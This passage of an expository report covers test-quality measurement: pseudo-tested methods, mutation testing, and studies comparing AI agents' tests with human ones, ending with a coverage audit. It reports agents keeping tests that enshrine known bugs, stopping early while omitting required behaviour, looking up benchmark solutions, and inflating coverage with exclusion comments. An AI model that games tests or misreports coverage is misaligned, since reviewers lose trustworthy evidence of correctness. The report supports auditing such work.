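To find pseudo-tested methods, Niedermayr and colleagues remove the logic of one method at a time and run the tests that cover it. If the method returns nothing, they leave its body empty. If it returns a simple value, they try two versions that each return a fixed value: false and true, 0 and 1, or an empty string and "A". A method counts as tested if any test fails on either version. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) is stricter about methods that return true or false, and calls them "partially-tested" if tests fail on only one of the two versions.

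Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the analysis on 21 open-source Java projects with their own tool, Descartes. Of the 28,808 covered methods they analysed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share in each project ranged from 1% to 46%. These mature projects predate coding agents, so a few pseudo-tested functions in an agent's pull request don't by themselves show that its tests are unusually bad.

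The causes resemble those in the catalogue of hollow tests. In Apache Commons Codec, a test called a comparison method on pairs of names but never checked the result. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair in the test data was wrong. In Apache Commons IO, a test checked that a class writing to two destinations wrote the same data to both. With the body of the writing method removed, both destinations were empty and therefore equal, so the test still passed. A static checker could have found the missing assertion in the first test, but it would probably miss the flaw in the second, because comparing two outputs looks like an exact check.

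Not every pseudo-tested method needs another test. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 of them with the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth the effort of more testing. The others included code for debug messages, generated code, rarely used features and methods too simple to bother with. One that did matter was an optimisation in a logic solver. Although 68 tests executed it, they all passed without it because the solver still gave the same answers. The developer had to write a more complex test to show its benefit.

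Stubs are also a crude fault. They remove all of the function's behaviour, and one correct assertion about one input is usually enough to detect that. Suite C does as well as suite D against the pair of stubs in the last row of the table, although suite C would miss both a wrong limit and a forgotten bulky rule.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing introduces many small faults into a program rather than removing a function. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. If all tests pass on the mutant, it survives.

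The tester first removes any tests that fail on the original program. A tool then creates mutants using a fixed list of rules, called mutation operators. Typical operators move the boundary of a comparison, reverse a condition, swap plus and minus, change a constant, delete a call or replace a return value. PIT is a common tool for Java, and Leith used cosmic-ray for Python. The tool discards mutants that can't compile, runs the tests on each of the others separately, and records which ones the tests kill. Pasternak and colleagues define the score as

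mutation score = |K| / |V|

where V is the set of valid mutants, meaning those that compiled, and K is the set of mutants that the tests killed. A hang or crash counts as a kill, as well as a failed assertion.

The table shows seven mutants of `delivery_fee`. Suites A and B kill none of them, because every mutant still returns a number.

| Change in the mutant | Suite C | Suite D | First order in suite D with a wrong fee |
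|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | killed | `(50, False)` |
| `50` becomes `51` | survives | killed | `(50, False)` |
| `and` becomes `or` | killed | killed | `(20, False)` |
| `not` disappears | killed | killed | `(60, False)` |
| `and not bulky` disappears | survives | killed | `(60, True)` |
| `0` becomes `1` | killed | killed | `(60, False)` |
| `5` becomes `6` | killed | killed | `(20, False)` |

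Suite C catches four of the seven mutants (57%), and suite D catches all seven. All four suites had 100% line and branch coverage, so the mutants reveal differences that coverage didn't. The surviving mutants also show what to add to suite C. Catching two of them requires an order of exactly 50, and catching the third requires a bulky order.

Suite D's full score depends on which mutants the tool made. An eighth mutant, which changes `50` to `49`, makes delivery free for an order of 49. Suite D tests no order between 20 and 50, so the mutant survives and the score falls to 7/8, or 87.5%. Adding `assert delivery_fee(49, False) == 5` kills it and brings the score back to 100%, though a ninth mutant could lower it again. Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues point out in *How Effective Mutation Testing Tools Are?* that the strength of mutation testing depends strongly on the tool. A score of 80%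 from one tool isn't comparable with 80% from another that uses different operators.

Mutation operators only alter code that exists. If the shop also offers free delivery to members but the agent forgot to implement it, there is no line about members to mutate. A test suite that never checks that rule could still kill every mutant.

A high mutation score can also come from crashes. In jsoup, a Java library for web pages, Vera-Pérez and colleagues found a method in which PIT created 69 mutants. The tests killed all of them, but only because each mutant crashed the program. When the researchers removed the whole method body, nothing crashed and the tests passed. Stubbing is therefore worth doing even for code with a perfect mutation score.

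### Equivalent mutants, flaky tests and running time

Some mutants are equivalent to the original, meaning they behave the same for every input. Suppose order totals are always whole numbers, and a tool changes `total >= 50` to `total > 49`. No order gives a different result, so no test can kill the mutant. Adding it to the previous eight would limit even the improved suite D to 8/9, or 89%. If totals can include fractions, the same change is a real fault, since an order of 49.50 would ship free.

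Niedermayr and colleagues note that detecting equivalent mutants is undecidable in general, so no program can recognise them all. Somebody has to inspect the surviving mutants, and equivalent mutants may account for part of any unexplained gap between a score and 100%. An agent told to reach 100% would have to find a way around them, perhaps by testing how the code is written instead of what it does.

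Mutants can be equivalent to each other, too. With whole-number totals, `total > 50` and `total >= 51` are the same rule, so the seven mutants in the table represent only six different faults. Counting that pair once raises suite C's score from 4/7 to 4/6, or 67%, without any change to its tests.

Stubs have fewer problems of this kind, because emptying a function usually changes a lot. The remaining cases are often easy to recognise. Vera-Pérez and colleagues skip methods that are already empty, only return a constant, or simply read or set one stored value.

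A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or on the order in which tests run. If it fails while the tool is testing a mutant, the tool records a kill. Suppose a suite has 20 hollow tests, each of which fails at random in 1% of runs. At least one will fail in 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of runs, so the suite would score about 18% without checking anything. The revert check and the vacuous-test rate have the same problem. Pasternak and colleagues drop tests that fail spuriously or pass only when they run together with others. Running the suite several times on the original code first will expose many flaky tests, but can easily miss one that fails in 1% of runs.

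Running time is the main practical obstacle. In a hypothetical project whose tests take two minutes, the revert check adds one run, or two minutes. Stubbing 200 functions separately, with two return values each, adds 400 runs, or over 13 hours. Testing 3,000 mutants would take 100 hours.

Tools greatly reduce this by running only the tests that reach the altered line and stopping at the first failure. Niedermayr and colleagues could analyse a medium-sized project with stubs in a few hours. Stubbing can require far fewer runs than full mutation testing. In SCIFIO, an imaging library studied by Vera-Pérez and colleagues, PIT made 7,598 mutants in just 62 pseudo-tested methods. *Descartes* (2018) presents stubbing as a possible compromise between coverage, which ignores assertions, and full mutation testing, which takes them into account but requires a great deal of computation.

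Testers can also run only a sample of the mutants. Pasternak and colleagues use at most 120 per project, which would take four hours instead of 100 in the invented project. If the true score is near 50%, a random sample of 120 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two separately sampled scores may be due to chance. Running both suites on the same sample gives a fairer comparison.

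The tool needs a time limit because some mutants never finish running. For instance, a mutation may make a loop count up forever instead of down. Niedermayr and colleagues set the limit at twice the duration of the slowest test on the original code. If the limit is too tight, the tool can wrongly record a kill when a test is slow only because the computer is busy.

### Whether mutation score predicts the detection of real faults

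Real bugs are hard to collect, but a tool can generate thousands of mutants. Researchers therefore often use a test suite's mutation score to estimate how well it catches real bugs. They have disagreed for years about how good that estimate is.

Early evidence was favourable but limited. For *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. The two earlier studies listed in Just's slides had 12 faults (1996) and 38 (2005). The 2014 experiment found a statistically significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults, which higher coverage alone didn't explain.

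It could, however, be a side effect of suite size. Adding tests to a suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more bugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random suites of 10 tests kill about 30% of mutants and catch a certain bug 20% of the time, while suites of 100 tests kill 70% and catch it 60% of the time. Across all the suites, score and bug detection rise together, but among suites of the same size, the score might be unrelated to whether a suite catches the bug.

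Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, tested this on a large set of real faults and found only weak correlations once they controlled for suite size. But the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more faults than randomly chosen suites of the same size. They concluded that mutants are good guidance for improving tests, even though the score is a weak predictor of real fault detection.

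A test suite with a higher score can still miss a bug that a lower-scoring suite catches. Suppose the programmer who wrote `delivery_fee` forgot about bulky orders. Suite C, with a test added for an order of exactly 50, kills six of the seven mutants (86%) but misses this bug. A suite containing only `assert delivery_fee(60, True) == 5` kills four (57%) and catches it. Most mutants have nothing to do with any given bug, so most of the difference between two scores may be irrelevant to it. But a tester who looked at the one mutant that survived the first suite would immediately see which test was missing.

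*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis for tests written by language models. Thirteen configurations of 11 models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one, the same criterion as in the revert check.

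For tests written from the fixed code, mutation score tracked bug detection across configurations, but only weakly among suites by the same model. Across the 13 configurations, average mutation score and average bug detection had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With every suite cut to 3, 5 or 10 tests, the correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.83. Mutation score might therefore help somebody choose between models, although a correlation based on 13 data points is quite uncertain. It is much less useful for deciding which of two pull requests by the same agent has the better tests. Average branch coverage also had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection across the configurations, so the extra work of mutation testing added very little for ranking models.

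Suite size mattered less than in the earlier studies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the suites were built differently. Earlier studies drew tests from a pool for the whole project, so a larger suite checked more behaviour. Here each suite tested one method, and a model might write more tests because the method was more complicated. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) even found that suites with more test functions tended to have lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31). Neither result justifies ignoring size when comparing two suites for the same code.

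*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) keeps the mutants and the number of tests fixed in its main experiments and changes only how the tests get their expected values, so a difference in score can't come from a difference in suite size. Where it compares suites of very different sizes, such as 4 tests against 81, it also reports kills per test.

Zhao and colleagues consider mutation testing inapplicable when the code may already be wrong, which is common with agents. In the earlier example, an agent writes `total > 50` and a matching test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of exactly 50. The wrong test passes and stays, but the tester would have to remove a correct test before starting because it would fail. If the tool then changes `>` to `>=`, it accidentally repairs the program, and the wrong test fails, which the tool counts as catching a bug.

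Even for correct code, nobody has established what counts as a good score. Leith found that individual tests from Django, a mature Python web framework, killed 50.0% of the mutants in the code they ran, and tests from pandas killed 45.7%. These scores are low partly because a test often runs code it isn't meant to check. Requiring every test to score, say, 80% would reject many tests from these two respected projects.

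The score can still help decide which tests to read first. Leith used AI agents to look for defects in the tests with the lowest kill rates from three projects, 138 in all, and the agents found 11 defective tests. They also examined the 25 tests with the highest kill rates in one of the projects and found no defects.

Even so, an unremarkable score can hide an obvious gap. Another test in Leith's sample covered code with separate branches for upper-case and lower-case text but checked only the upper-case one. It killed more than half of its mutants, but 35 of the 37 altered the surrounding code. Of the other two, the test killed the one that altered the upper-case branch and missed the one that altered the lower-case branch, which showed exactly which check was missing.

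## How strong agents' tests prove when the code is broken

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote tests in three 2026 experiments, with very different scores. Pasternak and colleagues gave them finished programs to read and test. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave them only a written specification. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* gave them a large code base and a request for tests of one behaviour.

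| Experiment | What the agent could see | What the score counts | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasternak and colleagues | the source code | killed mutants, made with generic rules | 81.8% | 72.4% |
| Egashira and colleagues | a specification | killed mutants, each breaking one requirement | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Scale Labs | the source code and a request | tasks in which the tests passed every check | 62.2% | 45.9% |

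Differences in reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts) explain only part of the gap between the three experiments' results. When Egashira and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from low to extra-high, its score rose from 31.3% to 46.5%, still far below 72.4%. The tasks and the scoring must account for much of the rest.

### Agents' tests compared with people's

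Pasternak and colleagues took 240 open-source projects with passing tests, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed the tests and had three agents write new ones: Claude Code with Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. The agents could run their tests but had no internet access. The researchers told them to write assertions that would fail if the code's behaviour changed, and not to write tests that assert nothing.

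| Average per project | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Line coverage | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Vacuous-test rate | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Number of tests | 299 | 162 | 47 | 263 |
| Lines of test code | 2,277 | 1,575 | 536 | 1,485 |

All three agents beat the human suites on mutation score, but the human suites ran only 76.2% of the lines on average, and tests can't kill a mutant in a line they never run. The agents' average lead in line coverage (14.2 percentage points) was almost as large as their lead in mutation score (14.7 points), so much of their advantage may come from testing code that the human suites didn't run. The agents also had an unlimited budget and no other work, while the maintainers of a small project have to decide which parts are worth testing.

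Remembering the projects may also have helped the agents. The researchers renamed identifiers and deleted most documentation to make the projects harder to recognise, but Codex's logs show that it still recognised some of them. In one run on PyJWT, a Python library for login tokens, it considered using what it knew of the project's original tests. The researchers didn't examine whether recognising projects improved its results.

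Leith avoided that problem by studying a private program, Extractor, which recovers descriptions of data formats from compiled Apple software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it from scratch over several weeks, along with 1,423 tests. Nobody had asked for tests in 78% of the episodes in which it wrote or edited them. Leith compared samples of these tests with mostly human-written ones from Django and pandas.

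| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the related code change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed by single tests, in lines the commit changed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed by single tests, in the code they cover | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Mutants killed by the whole suite | 58.8% | 58.3% (`utils` package only) | not measured |
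| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Django and pandas are more demanding baselines than most small projects, because maintainers review their new tests and many users report bugs. Extractor's result is still close to theirs. For the revert check in the first row, Leith could rule out, with 95% confidence, that Extractor's true rate is more than 3.3 points below Django's or more than 1.4 points below pandas'. The last row is less favourable to Claude, but it is based on six flawed tests in Extractor, five in Django and one in pandas.

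The main weakness is that the comparison depends on one AI-written program, in one language, from one family of models, developed under Leith's direction. Extractor's tests were also often committed in batches. The 234 tests behind the second row came from only 48 commits, so they provide less independent evidence than 234 separately committed tests would.

Leith therefore added tests that Claude had written for two large open-source systems, Quay and AWX. By the measure in the third row, the tests killed 44.8% of mutants in Quay and 58.8% in AWX, and Django's score falls between the two. However, people may have revised some of these tests before merging them.

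Quay also shows that the model's version matters. Tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws in 10.3% of cases (24 of 233), compared with 3.7% (8 of 214) for Opus 4.6 and later. Leith left the older models out of the main comparison, so the finding that Claude's tests are no weaker than people's applies only to the newer ones. The improvement may be one reason surveys of agents' tests from 2025 look worse.

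### Larger programs and unfinished test suites

The agents' lead over people shrank as projects grew. Pasternak and colleagues divided their projects into small (up to 1,000 lines of code), medium (1,000 to 5,000) and large (5,000 to 10,000).

| Mutation score | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small projects | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| Medium projects | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
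| Large projects | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |

Claude Code lost 11 points between small and large projects, about the same as people did. Codex lost 29 and finished slightly behind people, partly, it seems, because it stopped early. Codex wrote an average of 32 tests for small projects and only 58 for large ones, while Claude Code went from 152 to 503. Codex also spent less than three minutes on a large project, compared with about 38 minutes for Claude Code. Codex's line coverage fell from 93.5% to 75.5%.

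The researchers read the logs of 675 Codex runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 15.3% of them, Codex had skipped relevant source files or knowingly left out behaviour it was supposed to test. In 55.7%, coverage measurement wasn't set up and Codex didn't try to measure it. Codex ran its tests and fixed failures until everything passed, which told it nothing about code the tests didn't reach. The logs cover only one agent, so the other two may fail for different reasons.

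To address these failures, they then prompted Codex to list all source files before choosing what to test and to check that its inputs reached the intended code. They also asked it to work out expected results independently of the program's output, measure coverage, and add tests for important gaps. On 41 projects, line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%, while the vacuous-test rate barely changed (3.9% to 3.6%).

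A better prompt therefore seems worth using, but the tests written with it still missed about a quarter of the mutants. The comparison is between a single run with the new prompt and the average of three runs with the old one, and it can't show which of the instructions helped.

### Writing tests from a specification alone

An agent that builds something new has no finished program to test. Egashira and colleagues reproduced this situation with 165 command-line programs from *ProgramBench*, the benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its behaviour. They used a coding agent to turn each program's reference tests into a specification, typically about 5,600 words long. Other agents then made an average of 74 mutants per program, each of which violated one requirement, for example by making an option stop working.

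The agent under test received the specification and wrote a complete test suite. The researchers ran it on the original program, discarded every test that failed there, and ran the rest on the mutants. In a separate trial, the same models wrote the program from the same specification.

| Model | Mutants killed | Tests valid on the original program | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
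|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The researchers conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The percentages in the first and last columns are far apart, but they measure different things. A programmer can cover a whole class of inputs with one general rule, while a tester has to think of each input that might break the rule.

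In one example, a mutant of the code-search tool ast-grep ignored the second file given to a command that accepts several. A programmer who writes an ordinary loop over the files avoids this fault without thinking about it, but a tester catches it only by trying two files at once. Opus 5 tried two, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried only one. The researchers often saw tests that covered the main function but left out combinations of inputs.

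The low scores come from not trying inputs that would expose the bugs, rather than from uncertainty about the right answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the original program to find the correct output for any input, the share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped early in this experiment, writing about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Opus 5 wrote about 9% fewer. As in the experiment with source code, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score depended more on the size of the task than Opus 5's did. The score's correlation with the number of sections in the specification was −0.42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.16 for Opus 5.

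Ordinary documentation gives an agent much less to work with than the researchers' own specification. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score dropped from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from that documentation instead. A short request from a colleague may well leave out even more detail.

### Tests that also pass on a stub

Even when told to avoid vacuous tests, which check nothing, the agents in Pasternak and colleagues' experiment wrote them at rates between 8% and 14%. Their average was within half a percentage point of the human one. On large projects, Codex had a lower rate than people (7.9% against 13.6%), but its mutation score was also slightly lower because it wrote too few tests.

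*SWE Atlas* makes a stub check part of its pass mark. Its 90 test-writing tasks come from 11 open-source projects, and each describes a behaviour that lacks tests. An agent's answer has to pass three checks:

1. The agent lists every test it added, and a language model compares the list with the actual changes.
2. Every listed test passes on the original code and fails after the benchmark removes the relevant code or replaces it with a stub.
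3. A language model grades the tests against a checklist that software engineers wrote for the task. The tests have to satisfy all the mandatory items, which specify the cases they should cover.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, gives an example of a failure at the second step. The document manager paperless-ngx has a function that applies a rule to the messages in a mailbox, and the stub replaced its whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested the function on two messages that had already been seen. The test asserted that the result was 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that both messages were still there. All three assertions also hold if the function does nothing. The reference solution used unread messages, so it could assert that the counter rose from 0 to 2.

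GPT-5.4's test has some use, because it would fail if the program reprocessed old messages. It passes on the stub for the same reason that the correct free-delivery tests passed when `delivery_fee` always returned 0.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that agents rarely test what a function should leave unchanged, but a test that checks only that is likely to fail their stub check. An agent can test for unwanted changes and still pass the stub check by putting an old and an unread message in the same mailbox and asserting that only the unread one changes.

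The paper's best result for test writing was 44.4%, by GPT-5.4 in Codex, and scores have risen quickly since. On the late-2026 leaderboard from Scale Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 67.0%, followed by Opus 5 with 62.2%, Fable 5 with 55.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash with 53.7% and GPT-6 Astra with 50.7%. The margins of error are between 5 and 6 points, so the order of models with close scores is uncertain. Scale Labs changed the dataset in July 2026 because newer models had started to look up the projects' own solutions, so comparisons with earlier scores are less exact.

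Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of long programming tasks in open-source projects, according to an overview from Scale Labs. Test writing may be harder for Opus 5, but the scoring also makes 62.2% look worse than it is. Suppose a task has 10 mandatory items and an agent satisfies each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will satisfy all 10 in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰).

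### Tests that preserve a known error

Pasternak and colleagues found evidence in 75 of the 675 Codex runs (11.1%) that the agent had kept a test that checked for the wrong result. In one run, on the geometry library geometer, Codex noticed that the program calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr², but still wrote a test that required an area of 8π for a radius of 2 instead of 4π. In another project, Codex first wrote a test that checked for a clear error message about missing inputs. The program crashed with an unrelated error instead, so Codex changed the test to check for the crash.

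The task contributed to this, since the agent had to deliver a passing suite and couldn't edit the program. But the agent could still have left out the assertion or reported the error. The 11.1% is a share of runs, and a run counts even if only one test in a hundred is bad. The geometer suite had 104 passing tests.

Mutation testing can count such a test's failures as kills, as in the example of the wrong fee for an order of exactly 50. Agents can therefore have higher mutation scores and still write more tests that protect bugs. The new prompt forbade this practice, but the four metrics the researchers reported for that prompt wouldn't show whether the practice became less common.

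### Whether writing more tests helps

The experiments seem to disagree about whether writing more tests helps. Pasternak and colleagues attribute much of the agents' advantage to the number of tests they write, and Egashira and colleagues found that suites with more tests tended to kill more mutants. But in *SWE Atlas*, writing a lot of tests didn't lead to higher scores, and the model that scored best at launch under a common setup wrote the fewest.

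Most of this comes from the scoring. An extra test can raise a mutation score but never lower it. In *SWE Atlas*, every test has to fail on the stub, so one extra test that passes on it fails the whole task. If each test has a 5% chance of passing on the stub, an agent that writes 5 tests clears this check 77% of the time, and one that writes 20 clears it only 36% of the time.

The number of tests also doesn't explain Codex's lead over people in the 240 projects. Codex averaged 47 tests per project and people averaged 263, though a few enormous Python suites probably inflate the human average. The Rust projects allow a fairer comparison. In those, Codex averaged 33 tests and killed 73.0% of mutants, while people averaged 60 tests and killed 63.2%. Claude Code averaged 165 tests and killed 81.6%, about 9 percentage points more than Codex with five times as many tests.

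Counts of tests are a rough measure anyway, because a programmer can write suite D as one test or as four.

Adding more tests of the same kind soon helps very little. Egashira and colleagues combined the suites from Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash and ran them on all 12,130 mutants. Opus 5's suite alone killed 54%, and the three together killed 59%. The other 41% survived, which suggests that the models tend to overlook the same cases.

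*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found little evidence that writing tests helps agents write better code. It studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Each model wrote tests about as often on the tasks it solved as on those it failed, and GPT-5.2 wrote almost none but did about as well as top-ranking agents. When the researchers changed the prompts of four agents to make them write more or fewer tests, the number of issues the agents fixed did not change significantly.

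One explanation is that these tests did little checking. The agents used them mainly to observe the program's behaviour, and printed values more often than they asserted what those values should be. An agent can get the same information without writing a test. The study measured only whether the agent fixed the issue, so it doesn't show that agents should leave tests out of a pull request. A good regression test may catch a later mistake even if it has no effect on the current fix.

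### Why the scores disagree

The choice of mutants can greatly change a score. Egashira and colleagues favoured mutants that very few reference tests kill, and 73% of their final set fail exactly one test. Suppose we used the four lines of suite D as the reference tests for `delivery_fee` and kept only the mutants that fail exactly one line. Three of the seven mutants in the previous section would remain: the one with `>`, the one with `51` and the one without `and not bulky`. Suite C killed four of the original seven, or 57%, but it kills none of these three, so the same tests would score 0%.

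Suite D gets 100% in both cases, but in the second case that score is guaranteed, because the set contains only mutants that suite D catches. The set couldn't include the mutant that changes `50` to `49`, which suite D misses, so a suite that tests an order of 49 would get no credit for that test.

The reference suites in *TestSuiteBench* have the same advantage. An agent also wrote most of their tests, with access to the original program, so they aren't a human standard. The best score of 55.5% therefore shows that current agents miss many requirements that a test could check, but it doesn't show that people would do better.

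Neither kind of mutant is representative of real bugs. Generic rules produce many faults that almost any test would detect. Requirement-based mutants are subtler, but Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that these mutants may not resemble real faults either.

Access to the source code probably matters as well. Being able to run the program hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but running a program only shows the output for inputs that the agent thinks to try. Source code also shows which inputs might matter. For example, an agent that reads `and not bulky` learns that bulky orders are a special case. Egashira and colleagues didn't run a version with the source code visible, so it's unclear how much of the gap seeing the code would close.

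Leith's results seem to conflict most with theirs, but most of the scores are for individual tests and don't show whether any tests are missing. Deleting a random half of Extractor's tests would leave the average score of the rest about the same, even though the suite would protect much less of the program. An agent's tests can therefore be individually as good as people's and still leave out important cases. Only the whole-suite comparison addresses this, and it covers just Extractor and one part of Django.

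The human baselines aren't comparable either. Human test suites killed 70.6% of mutants on average in Pasternak and colleagues' small Python projects, while Leith measured 58.3% for Django's `utils` package. The two studies used different mutation tools, so the gap doesn't show that the small projects have better tests than Django.

The 240-project experiment most closely resembles the work of an agent that adds tests to a small, finished program, and its results are encouraging. An agent that builds a new feature from a written request is closer to the situation in *TestSuiteBench*, although it can read its own code. A reviewer of that agent's tests should look for conditions that the request mentions separately but no test combines, such as a large order that is also bulky.

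## Auditing a coverage figure

Agents often report a coverage percentage when they finish, and the pull request may show one too. According to GitHub's *Viewing code coverage on pull requests*, the pull request summary compares the whole branch's coverage with the default branch's (65% against 44% in its example) and lists the ten files whose coverage changed most. A rise like that may come from better tests, from tests that run more code without checking it, or from a change in which lines the tool counts.

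### Running more lines without checking them

The easiest way to run more lines is to call functions and ignore the results, as suite A does. In Python, a test can raise coverage without calling any function. Loading the file that contains `delivery_fee` executes the function's `def` line, one of its four lines, so a test that only imports the file gives the function 25% line coverage.

Broad end-to-end tests have a similar effect on a larger scale. Suppose a test starts the shop's website, places an order and checks that the server responds without an error. That one request might run 400 of the project's 1,000 lines. The test would reveal a crash in any of those lines, but it would still pass if every price on the page were wrong.

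An agent with a coverage target can also test only the code that is easy to run, since every line counts the same. It is likely to skip error handling, because a test has to make something go wrong first. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues found in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) that tests missed 86.0% of the error-handling lines (those in `try` and `catch` blocks) that agents added to Java programs, but only 13.3% of the added `if` lines. The 86.0% figure is based on just 43 lines. In Python, the tests missed 81.0% of error-handling lines and 62.5% of `if` lines, so the contrast is much weaker.

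### Counting fewer lines

If a project has 1,000 executable lines and its tests run 800 of them, its coverage is 80%. Telling the coverage tool to ignore 150 of the 200 untested lines raises coverage to 800/850, or 94%, with no new tests. Without the exclusions, the tests would have to run another 140 lines to reach 94%.

In coverage.py, the comment `# pragma: no cover` takes a line out of the count. On a line that opens a block, it takes out the whole block, so this one comment would make all of `delivery_fee` disappear from the report:

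```python
def delivery_fee(total, bulky):  # pragma: no cover
```

The settings file can also exclude every line that matches a pattern, or omit entire files. Some exclusions are reasonable, such as debugging aids, generated code, or code for an operating system that the test machine doesn't run. But excluding lines that calculate customers' bills raises the percentage just as much.

Unless coverage.py is configured with the location of the project's source code, it reports only on files that Python loaded during the tests, so a 200-line file that no test imports doesn't lower the coverage figure. Turning off branch measurement can also raise the figure. The single call with `(60, False)` gives `delivery_fee` 67% coverage with branch measurement and 75% without it.

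Some projects also count their test files in the coverage figure. Tests execute nearly all of their own lines, so adding 500 lines of test code to the 1,000-line project could raise its coverage from 80% to 87% (1,300 of 1,500 lines), even if the tests ran no more of the program than before.

### The audit

Suppose 100 of the project's 1,000 lines are new in an agent's pull request, and the tests run 30 of those. The agent has also excluded 150 untested lines, including 50 of its own new ones, and it reports 94% coverage. A reviewer can check the claim in four steps:

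1. Recompute coverage for the old and new versions with the same settings, ignoring the new exclusions. Before the change, the tests ran 770 of 900 lines, or 86%. They now run 800 of 1,000, or 80%, so coverage has fallen.
2. List every exclusion that the change adds, and ask for a reason for each one. They may be comments in the code, new patterns or omitted files in the settings, or altered options in the command that starts the tests.
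3. Compute diff coverage, which counts only the lines that the change adds or alters. Here it is 30/100, or 30%. With the agent's exclusions it would be 30/50, or 60%, so this step needs the original settings as well.
4. Find out which of the covered lines any assertion depends on. If it's only 12 of the 30, the tests check at most 12% of the new code.

For the first step, restoring the old settings file isn't enough, because the exclusion comments are in the code itself. In coverage.py, a reviewer can switch them off by setting `exclude_lines` to a pattern that matches nothing, since this replaces the default pattern. The tool will then also count lines that the project excluded long ago, so both versions need the same treatment. A text search finds new exclusion comments for the second step:

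```
git diff main...agent-branch | grep -E '^\+.*pragma: no (cover|branch)'
```

For the third step, Dipongkor and colleagues use the formula

diff coverage = covered added lines / (covered added lines + missed added lines)

and add up the lines from all changed files before dividing. Averaging the files' percentages instead can be badly misleading. If the tests run both new lines in one file and none of the 98 new lines in another, the average is 50%, but diff coverage is 2%.

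Diff coverage is most useful in large projects, where a single change barely affects the total. If the tests run 80,000 of a project's 100,000 lines, adding 100 lines, 30 of them covered, lowers total coverage from 80% to 79.95%. Zhou (2026) observes in *Change And Cover* that changed lines can remain untested even in projects with extensive test suites, and presents a tool that writes tests specifically for those lines.

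High diff coverage can still be misleading. If an agent deletes the line that checks a password, there is no added line to cover. If it changes `>=` to `>` in `delivery_fee`, all four suites run the altered line and give it 100% diff coverage, but only suite D fails.

### Checked coverage

Schuler and Zeller developed checked coverage to answer the question in the fourth step. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) explains that a statement counts as checked if it appears in a "dynamic backward slice" from an assertion. To build the slice, a tool starts with the value in the assertion and works backwards through the run, collecting every statement that influenced that value, including statements that computed part of it and conditions that decided which code ran. The coverage gap is ordinary coverage minus checked coverage, in percentage points.

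Suite A has no assertions, so it has no slices, and its checked coverage is 0%. The earlier `test_order`, which asserted only its own input, also scores 0%. Suite B, however, scores 100% for the body of `delivery_fee`, because the value it compares with `None` comes from one of the two `return` lines, and the `if` decides which. Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mind the Gap* that checked coverage can't detect an assertion that depends on the code but can never be false.

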